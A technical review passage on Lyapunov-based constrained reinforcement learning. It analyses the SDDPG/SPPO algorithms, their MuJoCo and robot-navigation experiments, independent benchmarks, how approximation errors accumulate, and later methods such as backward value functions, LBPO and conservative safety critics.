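The table lists each approximation with the part of the feasibility or improvement proof that it removes.

| Variant | Approximation | Part of the proof that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| All | Critics estimate $Q_D$ and the slack | $L$ may be too small to cover the baseline's costs, and the true $L(x_0)$ may exceed $d_0$ |
| SDDPG, SDDPG-a | Critics learn from older policies' data | Accuracy of $L$ in the states that the current policy visits |
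| SDDPG, SPPO | Constraint linearised in $\theta$ | $T_{\pi,d}[L]\le L$ holds only up to an error that grows with the step |
| SDDPG, SPPO | Average over sampled states | The inequality at each state, and so the bound $D_\pi\le L$ |
| SDDPG, SPPO | Average KL penalty with a tuned $\beta$ | The guarantee that the objective cost never rises |
| SDDPG | Gradient step without $H^{-1}$ | Even the averaged linear constraint may fail |
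| SDDPG-a, SPPO-a | $Q_L$ linearised around the baseline action | $T_{\pi,d}[L]\le L$ holds only near that action, and a zero gradient removes the constraint |
| SDDPG-a, SPPO-a | Nearest permitted action instead of the one with the lowest cost | The guarantee that the objective cost never rises |
| Action projection with a Gaussian policy | Correction of the mean only | The limit on the average over actions, unless $Q_L$ is linear in the action |

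## What the continuous-control experiments measured and where the guarantee weakens

Once critics, linear approximations and averages replace exact values, only experiments can show whether the policies stay within their limits. Chow and colleagues tested SDDPG, SPPO, SDDPG-a and SPPO-a on simulated robots. They also trained a navigation policy in simulation and ran it on a real robot.

### Four simulated tasks

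The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

| Task | Objective | Constraint cost | Longest episode | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | Run fast on two legs | 1 for each step at a speed above 1 | 200 steps | 50 |
| Point-Circle | Run around a circle of radius 15 | 1 for each step outside a strip that extends 2.5 to either side of the centre | 65 steps | 7 |
| Point-Gather | Collect 2 apples among 8 bombs | 1 for each bomb touched | 15 steps | 4 for DDPG, 2 for PPO |
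| Ant-Gather | Collect 8 apples among 8 bombs on four legs | 1 for each bomb touched | 500 steps | 10 for DDPG, 5 for PPO |

The constraint limits allow a good deal of unwanted behaviour. For example, the simulated cheetah can break the speed limit on a quarter of its steps and still satisfy the constraint.

The tasks also differ in how hard they test the constraint. In Point-Circle, the objective and the constraint conflict because most of the circle lies outside the permitted strip. In the two gathering tasks they partly agree, because the objective already deducts 10 points for each bomb in Point-Gather and 20 in Ant-Gather. Even an agent that ignores the constraint therefore has a reason to avoid bombs. The DDPG limit of 10 in Ant-Gather may not restrict the agent at all, because no policy can touch more than eight bombs if each one disappears once touched.

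### Returns and constraint costs in simulation

Each learning curve averages 10 runs with different random seeds. Chow and colleagues report that their algorithms "quickly stabilize the constraint cost below the threshold" and end with feasible policies and reasonable returns. Unconstrained DDPG and PPO exceed the cost limits, while the Lagrangian method's costs hover around them. "Quickly stabilize" doesn't specify how many early policies were over the limit.

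The experiments compared the Lagrangian method with the Lyapunov algorithms on four tasks, using DDPG and then PPO, for eight comparisons in all. In Point-Circle with DDPG, the Lagrangian method earned a much higher return than the Lyapunov algorithms but broke the constraint limit more often. In Point-Circle with PPO, it did about as well as they did on both return and staying within the limit. It did worse in the other six comparisons. In the three with DDPG, its return was well below that of at least one Lyapunov algorithm. In the three with PPO, it broke the limit during training, while the Lyapunov algorithms did not.

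The Lagrangian method was therefore most competitive in the task where the objective and the constraint conflict most clearly. One task is not enough to establish a pattern, but a designer whose problem resembles Point-Circle should not expect the large advantage found in the other tasks.

Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the constraint less. Chow and colleagues take this as support for their view that action projection makes less conservative updates. The DDPG versions learned faster than the PPO versions in three of the four tasks, which they attribute to DDPG's reuse of old data. The PPO versions kept to the limits better, including in the gathering tasks, where their limits were half as high. Because of that difference, the two families' returns in the gathering tasks are not directly comparable.

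### What the experimental design can support

Chow and colleagues tuned every algorithm by grid search. They varied the learning rates, the batch size, the KL penalty weight, and whether to use natural gradients and the safeguard update, a step that only lowers the constraint cost. They then reported the best result for each algorithm, judged by its return and a "certain degree of constraint satisfaction".

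Choosing the best curve for each algorithm treats the algorithms alike, but it makes the results a poor guide to a first attempt on a new task. Trying just two values for each of the five factors would give 32 settings, each with its own training run and constraint violations. The choice also favours settings that happened to do well on the seeds used.

The safeguard can bring a policy back under the limit without using a Lyapunov function, and neither version of the paper states which of the winning settings used the safeguard. The curves therefore cannot show how much of the safety came from the projections.

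The comparison with CPO is also indirect because Chow and colleagues represented CPO with their own algorithm, SPPO, which lacks CPO's line search. An advantage of SPPO-a over SPPO is evidence for action projection over parameter projection, but not evidence that either algorithm is safer than the original CPO.

Most results are shown as curves with a one-standard-deviation band rather than as counts of violations. If the runs are normally distributed and the top of the band just touches the limit, about 16% of runs exceed the limit at that point. A safety claim requires the number of policies that exceeded the limit in each run, and by how much.

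### The robot study

In the navigation task, a wheeled robot has to reach a goal it cannot see, without a map. It observes the goal's relative position, its own motion and 64 distance readings from a laser scanner with a range of 5 metres. It chooses a forward speed and a turning speed five times per second. The simulator adds random noise to the observations and the commands.

The robot trained in a simulated office of 22 by 18 metres, with goals 5 to 10 metres away and episodes of 100 steps. The constraint cost measures the robot's speed during contact with obstacles, and the limit on its total is 100. Chow and colleagues limited the total rather than the speed at every step so that the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it.

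The collision cost only partly reflects impact energy, because it grows in proportion to speed, while the energy grows with the square of speed. Ten steps of contact at a tenth of top speed cost as much as one step at top speed, although the fast impact has 100 times the energy of each slow one. The scale of the cost is also unclear. The published formula divides each step's speed by 100, so an episode's total is no more than an average speed. The robot's top speed is 7 km/h, or about 1.9 metres per second, which makes totals near 100 implausible, so the experiments probably used a different scale.

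The Lyapunov algorithms reached the goal within the episode's collision budget more often than the Lagrangian method or unconstrained DDPG. The Lagrangian policy tended to zigzag and had more collisions. However, Chow and colleagues report in both the 2019 preprint and the published version that every method settled at an average constraint cost above the limit. They blame errors in the neural networks and the randomness of the task, and suggest that the limit of 100 was overly conservative. In the preprint, they add that satisfying a constraint in a real-world problem usually takes much more training data than maximising the return.

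The suggestion about the limit doesn't fully explain the results, because a feasible policy existed: a robot that stands still has almost no collision speed. A strict limit can make the goal hard to reach, but an algorithm that keeps every policy feasible should then have produced a robot that stayed within the limit and often failed to arrive. These algorithms instead produced robots that usually arrived but exceeded the limit.

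Chow and colleagues next tested the policies in a larger simulated office of 60 by 47 metres, with goals up to 15 metres away. All methods succeeded less often as the distance grew. Both Lyapunov algorithms still succeeded more often than the other two methods and had lower constraint costs.

The SDDPG-a policy then controlled a 150-kilogram Fetch robot in a working office. The robot drove 500 metres in total, over five repetitions of 12 tasks, through narrow corridors and around people. It avoided fixed and moving obstacles and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. It also wobbled, which it had not done in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped.

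The results of the 60 robot runs are good evidence that the policy transfers to real hardware. The runs took place after training, so they provide little evidence about safety during training, and they included no other algorithm for comparison. Even if none of the runs had a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as about 5% per run at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is also weaker than 60 independent runs would provide, because the runs repeated the same 12 tasks.

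### From "safe" to "near-safe"

Chow and colleagues softened their claims between the preprint and the published version, although the task limits and the main results stayed the same. In the preprint's abstract, the agent must act "only through safe policies", and the algorithms work by "guaranteeing near-constraint satisfaction". The published abstract changes the policies to "near-safe" and replaces "guaranteeing" with "enforcing". The conclusion also changes from "achieve safe learning" to "enforce near-safe learning".

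The published version also states, more accurately, that the algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because they do not account for errors in the networks. But the introduction still claims that every update is safe if there are no such errors, which is too strong for parameter projection. In the earlier fork example, the averaged constraint allowed ten times the permitted cost even with exact critics.

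Kushwaha and Biron list the validity of learned Lyapunov functions as an open problem. A network can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions on the states that the current policy visits but violate them elsewhere. They also write that projection methods of this kind can enforce hard safety when the agent acts. That claim is too strong for action projection, because the projection relies on a learned critic and the limit applies only to an average.

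### Tests by other researchers

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) ran the most informative outside test in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*. They compared SDDPG-a with CPO, a Lagrangian version of PPO and their own method on 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots travel to goals or push boxes past obstacles. The robots are Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. For each task, they recorded the share of policies that exceeded the limit during training, a figure missing from the original curves.

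The averages below are calculated from Sikchi and colleagues' results and exclude one Point task in which the team found no safe policy, even by training on the constraint cost alone. Returns are relative to unconstrained PPO, with negative values set to zero.

| Method | Unsafe policies, Point and Car (7 tasks) | Return, Point and Car | Unsafe policies, Doggo (4 tasks) | Return, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
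| SDDPG-a | 42% | 34% | 0% | under 1% |
| CPO | 52% | 24% | 0% | under 1% |
| Lagrangian PPO | 52% | 50% | 56% | 4% |
| Unconstrained PPO | 100% | 100% | almost 100% | 100% |

SDDPG-a was somewhat safer than CPO on average and got more reward, in the same direction as the original results. But on the tasks where it learned anything useful, two in five of its policies broke the safety limit. On the Doggo tasks, it was perfectly safe but achieved almost nothing.

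If an algorithm steers each policy to the constraint limit and its errors are as likely to be too high as too low, a designer should expect about half the policies to exceed the limit.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that the safety of CPO and SDDPG comes mostly from backtracking, a recovery rule that responds to violations, rather than from the projection. But the projection seems to contribute something, because in their results a baseline named after the recovery rule had a larger share of unsafe policies than SDDPG-a in six of the eight Point and Car tasks, although it earned higher returns in most of them.

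The test was not neutral, because Sikchi and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had to write their own version of SDDPG-a when the original code was unavailable. They also encountered the problem described earlier, that the chain of baselines needs more memory with every update.

Shared benchmarks have mostly omitted the method. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) implements eight algorithms, including CPO, a Lagrangian method and the one-step safety layer from which action projection derives, but no Lyapunov projection. It covers only algorithms that learn from the current policy's data, which excludes the DDPG variants. A comparison of implementations in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) covers CPO, two Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS. There appears to be no independent benchmark test of the Lyapunov projections from 2025 or 2026, although a comparison inside a paper about a newer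 method would be easy to miss.

### How small breaches add up

The proof of feasibility requires $T_{\pi,d}[L](x)\le L(x)$ at every state. Suppose that, because of approximation errors, the new policy satisfies this only up to an amount $\zeta$:

$$T_{\pi,d}[L](x)\le L(x)+\zeta\quad\text{at every non-terminal }x.$$

With discounting, adding a constant $\zeta$ to $L$ raises $T_{\pi,d}[L]$ by $\gamma\zeta$. Applying the operator to both sides therefore gives

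$$T_{\pi,d}^2[L]\le T_{\pi,d}[L]+\gamma\zeta\le L+\zeta+\gamma\zeta.$$

After $k$ applications the added term is $\zeta(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{k-1})$, which approaches $\zeta/(1-\gamma)$. The left-hand side approaches $D_\pi$, and $L(x_0)\le d_0$, so

$$D_\pi(x_0)\le d_0+\frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Without discounting, the error is added once per step of the episode, and the bound becomes $d_0+\zeta\,\mathbb E[T^*\mid x_0,\pi]$, where the expectation is the expected episode length under the new policy $\pi$.

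With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\zeta=0.1$, the total may exceed the limit by 10, which is a fifth of the limit in HalfCheetah-Safe and more than the whole limit in Point-Circle. The limits in these tasks apply to the number of steps or bombs over a full episode, so the undiscounted version gives the fairer comparison.

| Task | Limit | Possible excess with $\zeta=0.1$ | Largest $\zeta$ that keeps the excess within 10% of the limit |
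|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | 50 | 20 | 0.025 |
| Point-Circle | 7 | 6.5 | 0.011 |
| Point-Gather (DDPG / PPO) | 4 / 2 | 1.5 | 0.027 / 0.013 |
| Ant-Gather (DDPG / PPO) | 10 / 5 | 50 | 0.002 / 0.001 |

These are worst cases, in which the policy breaches the constraint by the full $\zeta$ at every step. An exact formula shows what happens in between. Let $n_\pi(x)$ be the expected number of visits to $x$ under the new policy. Without discounting,

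$$D_\pi(x_0)=L(x_0)+\sum_x n_\pi(x)\Big(T_{\pi,d}[L](x)-L(x)\Big).$$

States where the policy needs less than its allowance offset states where it needs more. The two junctions illustrate this. In the earlier distillation example, with a constant auxiliary cost of 0.25, the fitted network enters each hazard with probability 0.26 instead of 0.2. The breach at each junction is $0.26\times1.25-0.25=0.075$. Inside a hazard, the agent has 0.25 of unused allowance, and it makes 0.52 hazard visits per episode. The true constraint cost is therefore

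$$0.5+2\times0.075-0.52\times0.25=0.52.$$

For an expected length of 2.52 steps, the worst-case bound is about 0.69. The actual excess is above zero, but only about a tenth of what the bound allows.

The size of $\zeta$ depends on the critic's error and on how far the policy moves. If the critic's estimate of $Q_L$ is wrong by at most $e$ for every action at $x$, the breach at $x$ is at most $2e\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$, where $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ is the total variation distance between the new policy and the baseline. An error of 0.5 and a distance of 0.1 can produce a breach of 0.1. A policy with one Gaussian action moves that far when its mean shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation. In HalfCheetah-Safe the constraint value can be as high as 200, so an error of 0.5 would be a very good fit.

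An error that is the same for every action at a state cancels out of the Lyapunov constraint but not out of the slack. If the critic underestimates the baseline's constraint cost at the start by $b$, the estimate of the unused constraint budget is too large by $b$, and the bound rises to $d_0+b+\zeta\,\mathbb E[T^*\mid x_0,\pi]$.

Measuring each new policy's cost accurately keeps these errors from building up across updates, because any excess over the limit shows up as negative slack before the next update. An agent that relies on the same biased critic each time can stay over the limit indefinitely.

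### Repairs and their costs

Chow and colleagues offer two practical repairs. The first is the safeguard update. When the current policy is infeasible, the agent ignores the objective and moves its parameters in the direction that lowers the constraint cost fastest:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_{\text{sg}}\nabla_\theta D_{\pi_\theta}(x_0)\quad\text{at }\theta=\theta_k.$$

When there are several constraints, the safeguard update reduces the cost of the one with the worst violation. A learning rate $\alpha_{\text{sg}}$ much larger than the usual one quickly returns the policy to satisfying the constraints, but Chow and colleagues warn that it may make the policy overly conservative.

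The safeguard acts only after the agent has run an unsafe policy and detected the violation. Suppose the constraint cost in HalfCheetah-Safe varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10. Over 20 episodes the standard error is about 2.2, so an average of 52 is too close to the limit of 50 to establish whether the policy exceeds it. The agent can wait for more data and risk more violations, or apply the safeguard at once and sometimes give up return when the policy was already within the limit.

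The second repair is to train with a tighter limit, $d_0(1-\delta)$. This acts before a violation and addresses the tendency to exceed the limit half the time. Covering the worst case with $\zeta=0.1$ would require $\delta=0.4$ in HalfCheetah-Safe and 0.93 in Point-Circle, and no $\delta$ would be enough in Ant-Gather. A designer can choose a more useful value from the measured spread. If the true costs of successive policies scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 3, a target of 45 keeps about 95% of them below a limit of 50, so $\delta=0.1$.

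Tightening the limit lowers the return even when the critics are accurate. At the junctions, $\delta=0.2$ reduces the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the best possible cost from 8 to 8.6. Tightening can also make the starting policy infeasible. For example, a baseline with a constraint cost of 0.45 satisfies the original limit but exceeds the tightened one.

Smaller steps reduce the breach itself. Halving the distance from the baseline halves the part of $\zeta$ that comes from critic errors and cuts the error of a linear approximation to about a quarter. The agent then needs roughly twice as many updates to travel the same distance, with fresh data for each. Smaller steps don't reduce the bias $b$ in the slack, so they work best with a tightened limit.

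Chow and colleagues also mention an option from the work on CPO, which is to smooth a constraint cost that is zero almost everywhere. For example, an agent might incur a small cost for coming near a bomb, so that it learns about the danger before touching one. This requires the designer to know where the dangers are.

### What to measure

The exact formula for $D_\pi(x_0)$ holds for any function $L$ that is zero at the end of the episode, including a badly trained one. A designer can therefore test the learned function $\hat L$ directly, without knowing whether it matches the baseline's true costs. For each observed step from $x$ to $x'$, the quantity

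$$d(x)+\hat L(x')-\hat L(x)$$

is a noisy sample of the breach at $x$. A single sample says little because the next state is random, but a simulator can restart from the same state many times and average the results.

The training log proposed for safe DQN and safe DPI compares real constraint costs with the critic's prediction, which shows the error $b$ in the slack if both use the same discounting. The table lists further measurements.

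| Measurement | How to obtain it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| True constraint cost of each policy | New episodes after each update, without discounting, for each run separately | How many policies broke the limit, and by how much |
| Share of states in breach, and average size of the breach | Averaged samples of the quantity above, at states that the new policy visits | Where $\hat L$ fails, and whether a few states cause most of the excess |
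| Number of safeguard updates | A counter in the training loop | How often the projection failed to keep the policy feasible |
| Results with the projection off and the safeguard on | A separate set of training runs | How much the Lyapunov constraint contributes |

The first measurement needs the most data, since it uses episodes that the agent could otherwise learn from. These test episodes take only computing time in simulation, but on a real robot they wear out the same motors as the training episodes, so the designer has to count their constraint cost as well.

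## Later constructions that address particular weaknesses

Later researchers kept a condition at each state but changed how the agent obtains it, usually to fix one weakness at a time. Some also changed what they limit. A limit on expected cost, a limit on the probability of ever reaching a hazard, and a rule that the agent must never enter an unsafe state are different requirements, and a proof that a method meets one does not show that it meets the others.

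### Unused budget: adding the cost already incurred

The constant auxiliary cost spreads the slack over all the steps of an episode, so the agent can use only a small part of it in any one state. Satija and colleagues instead estimate how much constraint cost the agent has usually incurred by the time it reaches a state, and let the agent use whatever remains of the threshold.

At any step of an episode, the total constraint cost is the cost up to and including the current state $x$, plus the cost from $x$ onwards, minus $d(x)$, which both parts include. An ordinary critic estimates the cost from $x$ onwards. The cost so far is the backward value function,

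$$\overleftarrow D_\pi(x)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{t}d(x_k)\,\Big|\,x_t=x,\;\pi\Big],$$

an average over all the routes by which $\pi$ reaches $x$. The update then chooses the best action probabilities that satisfy

$$\sum_a\pi(a|x)\,Q_D(x,a)+\overleftarrow D_{\pi_B}(x)-d(x)\;\le\;d_0\quad\text{for every }x,$$

where $Q_D$ is the baseline's constraint critic.

The agent learns the backward function as it learns any critic, except that the target for a state is its own constraint cost plus the current estimate for the *previous* state rather than the next state. It can learn from ordinary episodes, but they must come from the current policy, because older policies may have reached the same state by other routes.

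The agent no longer needs a Lyapunov function or an auxiliary cost. Satija and colleagues count constructing the constraint without a linear programme as an advantage. The constant auxiliary cost does not need a linear programme either, and the saving over it is small because a backward critic replaces the critic for episode length.

The theory assumes that, under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and does not return to states in a fixed cycle. Each state then has a stable long-run share of the agent's time, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible previous state. The two junctions violate this assumption, even if a new episode starts as soon as the last one ends, because the cautious policy never reaches a hazard. Satija and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the assumption and their experiments.

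### How the backward constraint can spend a budget twice

At the junctions we can calculate the backward values directly. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the baseline's probabilities of entering the hazards, and $p_1'$ and $p_2'$ the new ones. The agent has incurred nothing at $s_1$ and an average of $p_1$ at $s_2$, so the two constraints are

$$p_1'+p_2\le0.5,\qquad p_1+p_2'\le0.5.$$

From the cautious baseline, both new probabilities may rise to 0.5, whereas the constant auxiliary cost allowed only 0.2. Changing the policy only at $s_2$ would reach the optimal policy in one update. But the agent updates both junctions at once, which raises the expected constraint cost to 1, twice the threshold. This happens because each constraint assumes the other junction keeps its old probability, so both updates use the same slack. A valid Lyapunov function prevents this.

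No policy can satisfy the constraint at the hazards either. An agent in $h_1$ has already incurred a cost of 1, and nothing it does afterwards can bring the total down to 0.5, so a designer would have to exempt such states.

Satija and colleagues prevent overspending with a separate limit on the size of each update. Their Theorem 3.1 states that a feasible policy stays feasible if, at every state,

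$$\mathrm{TV}(x)\le\frac{d_0-D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{2\,\overline T^2D_{\max}},$$

where $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ is now the distance between successive policies. A change of this size raises the expected future cost at one state by at most $2\,\overline TD_{\max}\mathrm{TV}(x)$. An episode has at most $\overline T$ steps, so the total rise cannot exceed the slack. This argument never uses the backward constraint. Any update this small would be safe, including one that ignored the constraint cost altogether.

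The right-hand side is the same as in the slack requirement of Chow and colleagues' Assumption 1, which limits the distance to the unknown optimal policy. A limit on the distance between successive policies is easier to enforce, but it makes progress very slow. At the junctions, each update can use only a sixteenth of the remaining slack. The agent needs 72 updates to use 99% of its budget, and it ends at a cost of 8.75, which safe policy iteration almost reaches in three updates. On Satija and colleagues' own grid, a pit costs 10, the threshold is 20 and episodes last up to 200 steps. The largest permitted distance is 0.000025, so switching completely from one action to another in a single cell would take at least 40,000 updates.

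Satija and colleagues also prove that the return never falls between updates. Their proof assumes that the old policy satisfies every backward constraint, which is false at the junctions whenever the constraint applies to the hazards. They do not establish how far the final policy may be from the optimum. They criticize the Lyapunov method for requiring knowledge of the distance to the optimal policy, but this criticism applies only to its optimality theorem, not to its feasibility proof.

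### The direct comparison from a random start

Besides the grid with pits, Satija and colleagues compared the backward method with a Lyapunov learner on Point-Gather, Point-Circle and a speed-limited cheetah. They trained both methods with PPO and with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler policy gradient algorithm, and ran each combination ten times. The backward method stayed within the limit for most of the training and kept to it much more closely than the Lyapunov method did, especially with A2C.

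The exception was Point-Circle with PPO. Some runs ended with a good policy within the limit, while others got stuck in infeasible states, so an average over the runs describes neither outcome.

As on the grid, every run began with a random policy. The results therefore measure how well each method gets within the limit and stays there, but give little evidence about which better preserves a policy that starts out feasible. Satija and colleagues also kept the better result from runs with and without the safeguard, and from runs with the original limit and with one 20% tighter. Their published A2C algorithm does not enforce the small steps that Theorem 3.1 requires, so the good results support the backward constraint as a heuristic but do not test the theorem.

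### Updates that cross the limit: a logarithmic barrier

Action projection often places the agent exactly on the boundary of the linearised constraint, where any underestimate by the critic causes a breach. Sikchi and colleagues try to keep the policy away from the boundary. Their method, Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization (LBPO), uses the same Lyapunov constraint with the constant auxiliary cost $\tilde\epsilon$, but turns it into a penalty on the action $a$:

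$$\psi(x,a)=-\beta\log\Big(\tilde\epsilon-\big[Q_D(x,a)-Q_D(x,a_B)\big]\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the increase in constraint cost over the baseline action $a_B$. The penalty grows without bound as this increase approaches $\tilde\epsilon$. The agent minimises the expected objective cost plus this penalty, averaged over the states the current policy visits. This minimisation stays within a trust region that limits the KL divergence. A larger $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious.

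If the agent could solve this problem exactly at every state, with an exact critic, it would stay strictly inside the constraints. In practice, LBPO uses only the gradient at the baseline, where the bracket is zero. The gradient of the penalty there is

$$\nabla_a\psi=\frac{\beta}{\tilde\epsilon}\,\nabla_aQ_D(x,a)\quad\text{at }a=a_B.$$

The barrier therefore works like a Lagrange multiplier of $\beta/\tilde\epsilon$ that the agent resets at every update. With $\beta=0.005$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier is 0.02 when the slack is 25, 0.5 when it is 1, and 5 when it is 0.1. As the slack shrinks, the update shifts smoothly toward mainly lowering the constraint cost, whereas a safeguard takes effect only after the limit has been broken.

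The calculation never uses the steep part of the barrier, which is supposed to stop the agent at the boundary. The linearised problem also sends the agent to the edge of the trust region regardless of the slack, so a step can cross the limit. If the starting policy minimises the constraint cost, the gradient of $Q_D$ may be zero, in which case the barrier has no effect on the first update. This failure also affects both projections.

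LBPO's measured results are nevertheless the best of any construction here that uses the Lyapunov constraint. On the seven Point and Car tasks where Sikchi and colleagues could find a safe policy, 1.6% of LBPO's policies exceeded the limit during training, compared with 42% for their version of SDDPG-a. LBPO's average return on these tasks was 43% of unconstrained PPO's, while SDDPG-a's was 34%. On the remaining Point task, 34% of LBPO's policies were unsafe, compared with 98% of SDDPG-a's. On the four Doggo tasks, LBPO had no unsafe policies but earned less than 1% of the unconstrained return, so it was no more useful there than the other methods.

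To isolate the effect of critic error, Sikchi and colleagues built a small problem in which an agent moves on a plane for ten steps, and its reward and constraint cost both equal its distance from the origin. When they gave the constraint critic fewer samples, violations rose quickly for CPO and SDDPG but much less for LBPO. The growing multiplier may explain this, because it slows the agent before the agent has used the whole budget.

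LBPO also has practical drawbacks. It must start from a feasible policy, which Sikchi and colleagues obtained by first training on the constraint cost alone. The logarithm is undefined when the slack is negative, so a policy that exceeds the limit needs a separate recovery rule. LBPO learns its critics from the current policy's data, so unlike DDPG it cannot reuse old episodes. However, it has no projection layer and therefore doesn't need to store a chain of earlier baselines. The benchmark averages come from only three seeds per task.

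### No feasible start: predicting violations

Jeddi and colleagues try to remove the need for a feasible starting policy. They keep safe DQN and add a second model that predicts the probability of a violation over the next few steps. This model is an ensemble of networks trained on different resamples of the data, with some units switched off at random for each prediction. Disagreement among the predictions is a sign that the agent is in a situation unlike those in its training data. A transformer, a network that can weigh information from many earlier steps, summarises the episode so far, which helps when the agent sees only part of the map.

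The agent then takes the actions that minimise

$$\lambda_e\,\mathbb E[P_{CV}]+\lambda_v\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[P_{CV}]},$$

where $P_{CV}$ is the predicted probability of a violation. A positive $\lambda_v$ would steer the agent away from uncertain actions. Jeddi and colleagues print $\lambda_v=-2000$, which does the opposite. Suppose $\lambda_e$ is 1,000. An action with a predicted probability of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 80, while one with a probability of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0. The agent would take the second action, which is both riskier and less certain.

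Jeddi and colleagues defend the choice by saying that safe DQN already keeps exploration safe, but safe DQN guarantees this only if it starts from a feasible policy, which is the requirement they set out to remove. In addition, the Lyapunov constraint applies to the policy network, while the predictor selects the actions the agent takes. They offer no new safety theorem for the combined system.

In the grid worlds, the combined method satisfied the limit even in early episodes and received more reward than safe DQN. It also found a safe policy on the map with moving obstacles, where the agent saw a window of 5 by 8 cells and was allowed to hit at most ten obstacles. These results are encouraging for a random start. However, the combined method differs from safe DQN in its memory, its violation predictor and its rule for choosing actions, so the comparison cannot show whether the uncertainty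 estimates made the agent safer.

### Critics that underestimate danger: deliberate pessimism

Data from a cautious policy contain little evidence about hazards, so a critic trained on them may rate hazards as safe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a critic to overestimate danger. The method limits the probability of a catastrophic failure that ends the episode, such as a robot falling over, and does not construct a Lyapunov function.

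Their critic $Q_C(x,a)$ estimates the probability of failure after action $a$. They add the following term to its usual training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[Q_C(x,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(x,a)\big]\Big).$$

Minimising this term lowers the estimates for actions in the stored data and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried therefore looks more dangerous than the data alone suggest.

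The same idea would suit a Lyapunov critic, because raising only the estimates for unfamiliar actions tightens the Lyapunov constraint. In the earlier junction example, an estimate of 0.375 per hazard visit led the agent to break the limit. A pessimistic estimate of 2 would allow a probability of $0.25/2.25\approx0.11$ at each junction, for a constraint cost of 0.22. The agent would stay safe but lower its objective cost only to 10.

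Bharadhwaj and colleagues also use the critic when the agent acts. The agent samples an action from its policy and takes it only if $Q_C(x,a)$ is at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the slack. This threshold equals the constant auxiliary cost, but the Lyapunov constraint applies it to the *increase* in cost over the baseline, while this rule applies it to the whole probability of failure. With a limit of 0.03, a discount factor of 0.99 and no recent failures, the agent rejects any action with an estimated failure probability above 0.0003. If 100 samples all fail the test, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

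Their Theorem 1 bounds the failure probability after each update. In the notation used for CPO, with probability at least $1-\omega$,

$$D_\pi(x_0)\le d_0+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_D}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate with a finite sample, and it grows as $\omega$ shrinks. The last term is the excess that CPO already permits, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of how much an action raises the risk. Pessimism can therefore offset the error from the policy step. But with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\Delta$ would have to be 14 times $\varepsilon_D$ to cancel that error completely. Every update would then have to reduce the true risk by a large amount, which is impossible when the policy is already nearly safe.

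The experiments covered five simulated tasks, in which a point agent and a car avoided traps, a robot arm pushed blocks, and a four-legged robot walked without falling. They used a failure limit of 0.03 and four seeds. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, including CPO, with similar or better reward. Failures still occurred when they set the limit to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate did fall below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. They accept that an agent given only a failure signal must fail a few times to learn what failure is. The walking robot, however, started with a controller that could already stand. None of the comparisons included a Lyapunov method.

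### Limiting the chance of ever reaching a hazard

The flag that Chow and colleagues add to the state turns the probability of ever meeting a hazard into an expected total. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, build a Lyapunov function on this encoding for a different purpose, to identify the starting states from which the agent can keep that probability below a tolerance $\alpha$.

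One later construction requires $L\le\alpha$ at every state that the current policy already makes safe (the safe set), instead of at one start state. The auxiliary cost is the smallest ratio of unused tolerance to expected remaining time over all states in this set. If every update satisfies the Lyapunov constraint exactly, every state in the safe set stays in it, and others may join. However, a single state with almost no tolerance left drives the auxiliary cost towards zero everywhere. Such states are common at the edge of the set, where the agent has most to learn.

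In the junction example with $\alpha=0.5$ and the cautious baseline, the unused tolerance is 0.5 at both junctions. The remaining time is two steps from $s_1$ and one from $s_2$, so the auxiliary cost is 0.25. The allowances are 0.5 at $s_1$, 0.25 at $s_2$ and 1.25 at an unvisited hazard. After the first hazard the flag is down and every allowance is zero. The Lyapunov constraints give $p_1\le0.25$ and $p_2\le0.2$, where $p_2$ applies only if the agent avoided $h_1$. The probability of meeting a hazard is then at most $0.25+0.75\times0.2=0.4$.

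Huh and Yang's Proposition 1, as printed, uses a weaker condition, which requires one application of the Bellman operator to stay below $\alpha$ instead of $L$. At $s_2$ this would permit $p_2=0.4$ and raise the total probability to 0.55, above the tolerance. Their update rules use the correct condition, so an implementation should follow those.

The main policy's only task is to minimise the probability of reaching a hazard. Ordinary policy improvement already does this without raising the risk at any state, so the Lyapunov constraint can only hinder it, for example by excluding a safer action that takes longer. The constraint is useful for a second, exploratory policy, which takes as much risk as the constraint allows so that the agent visits the edge of the safe set and learns what is there.

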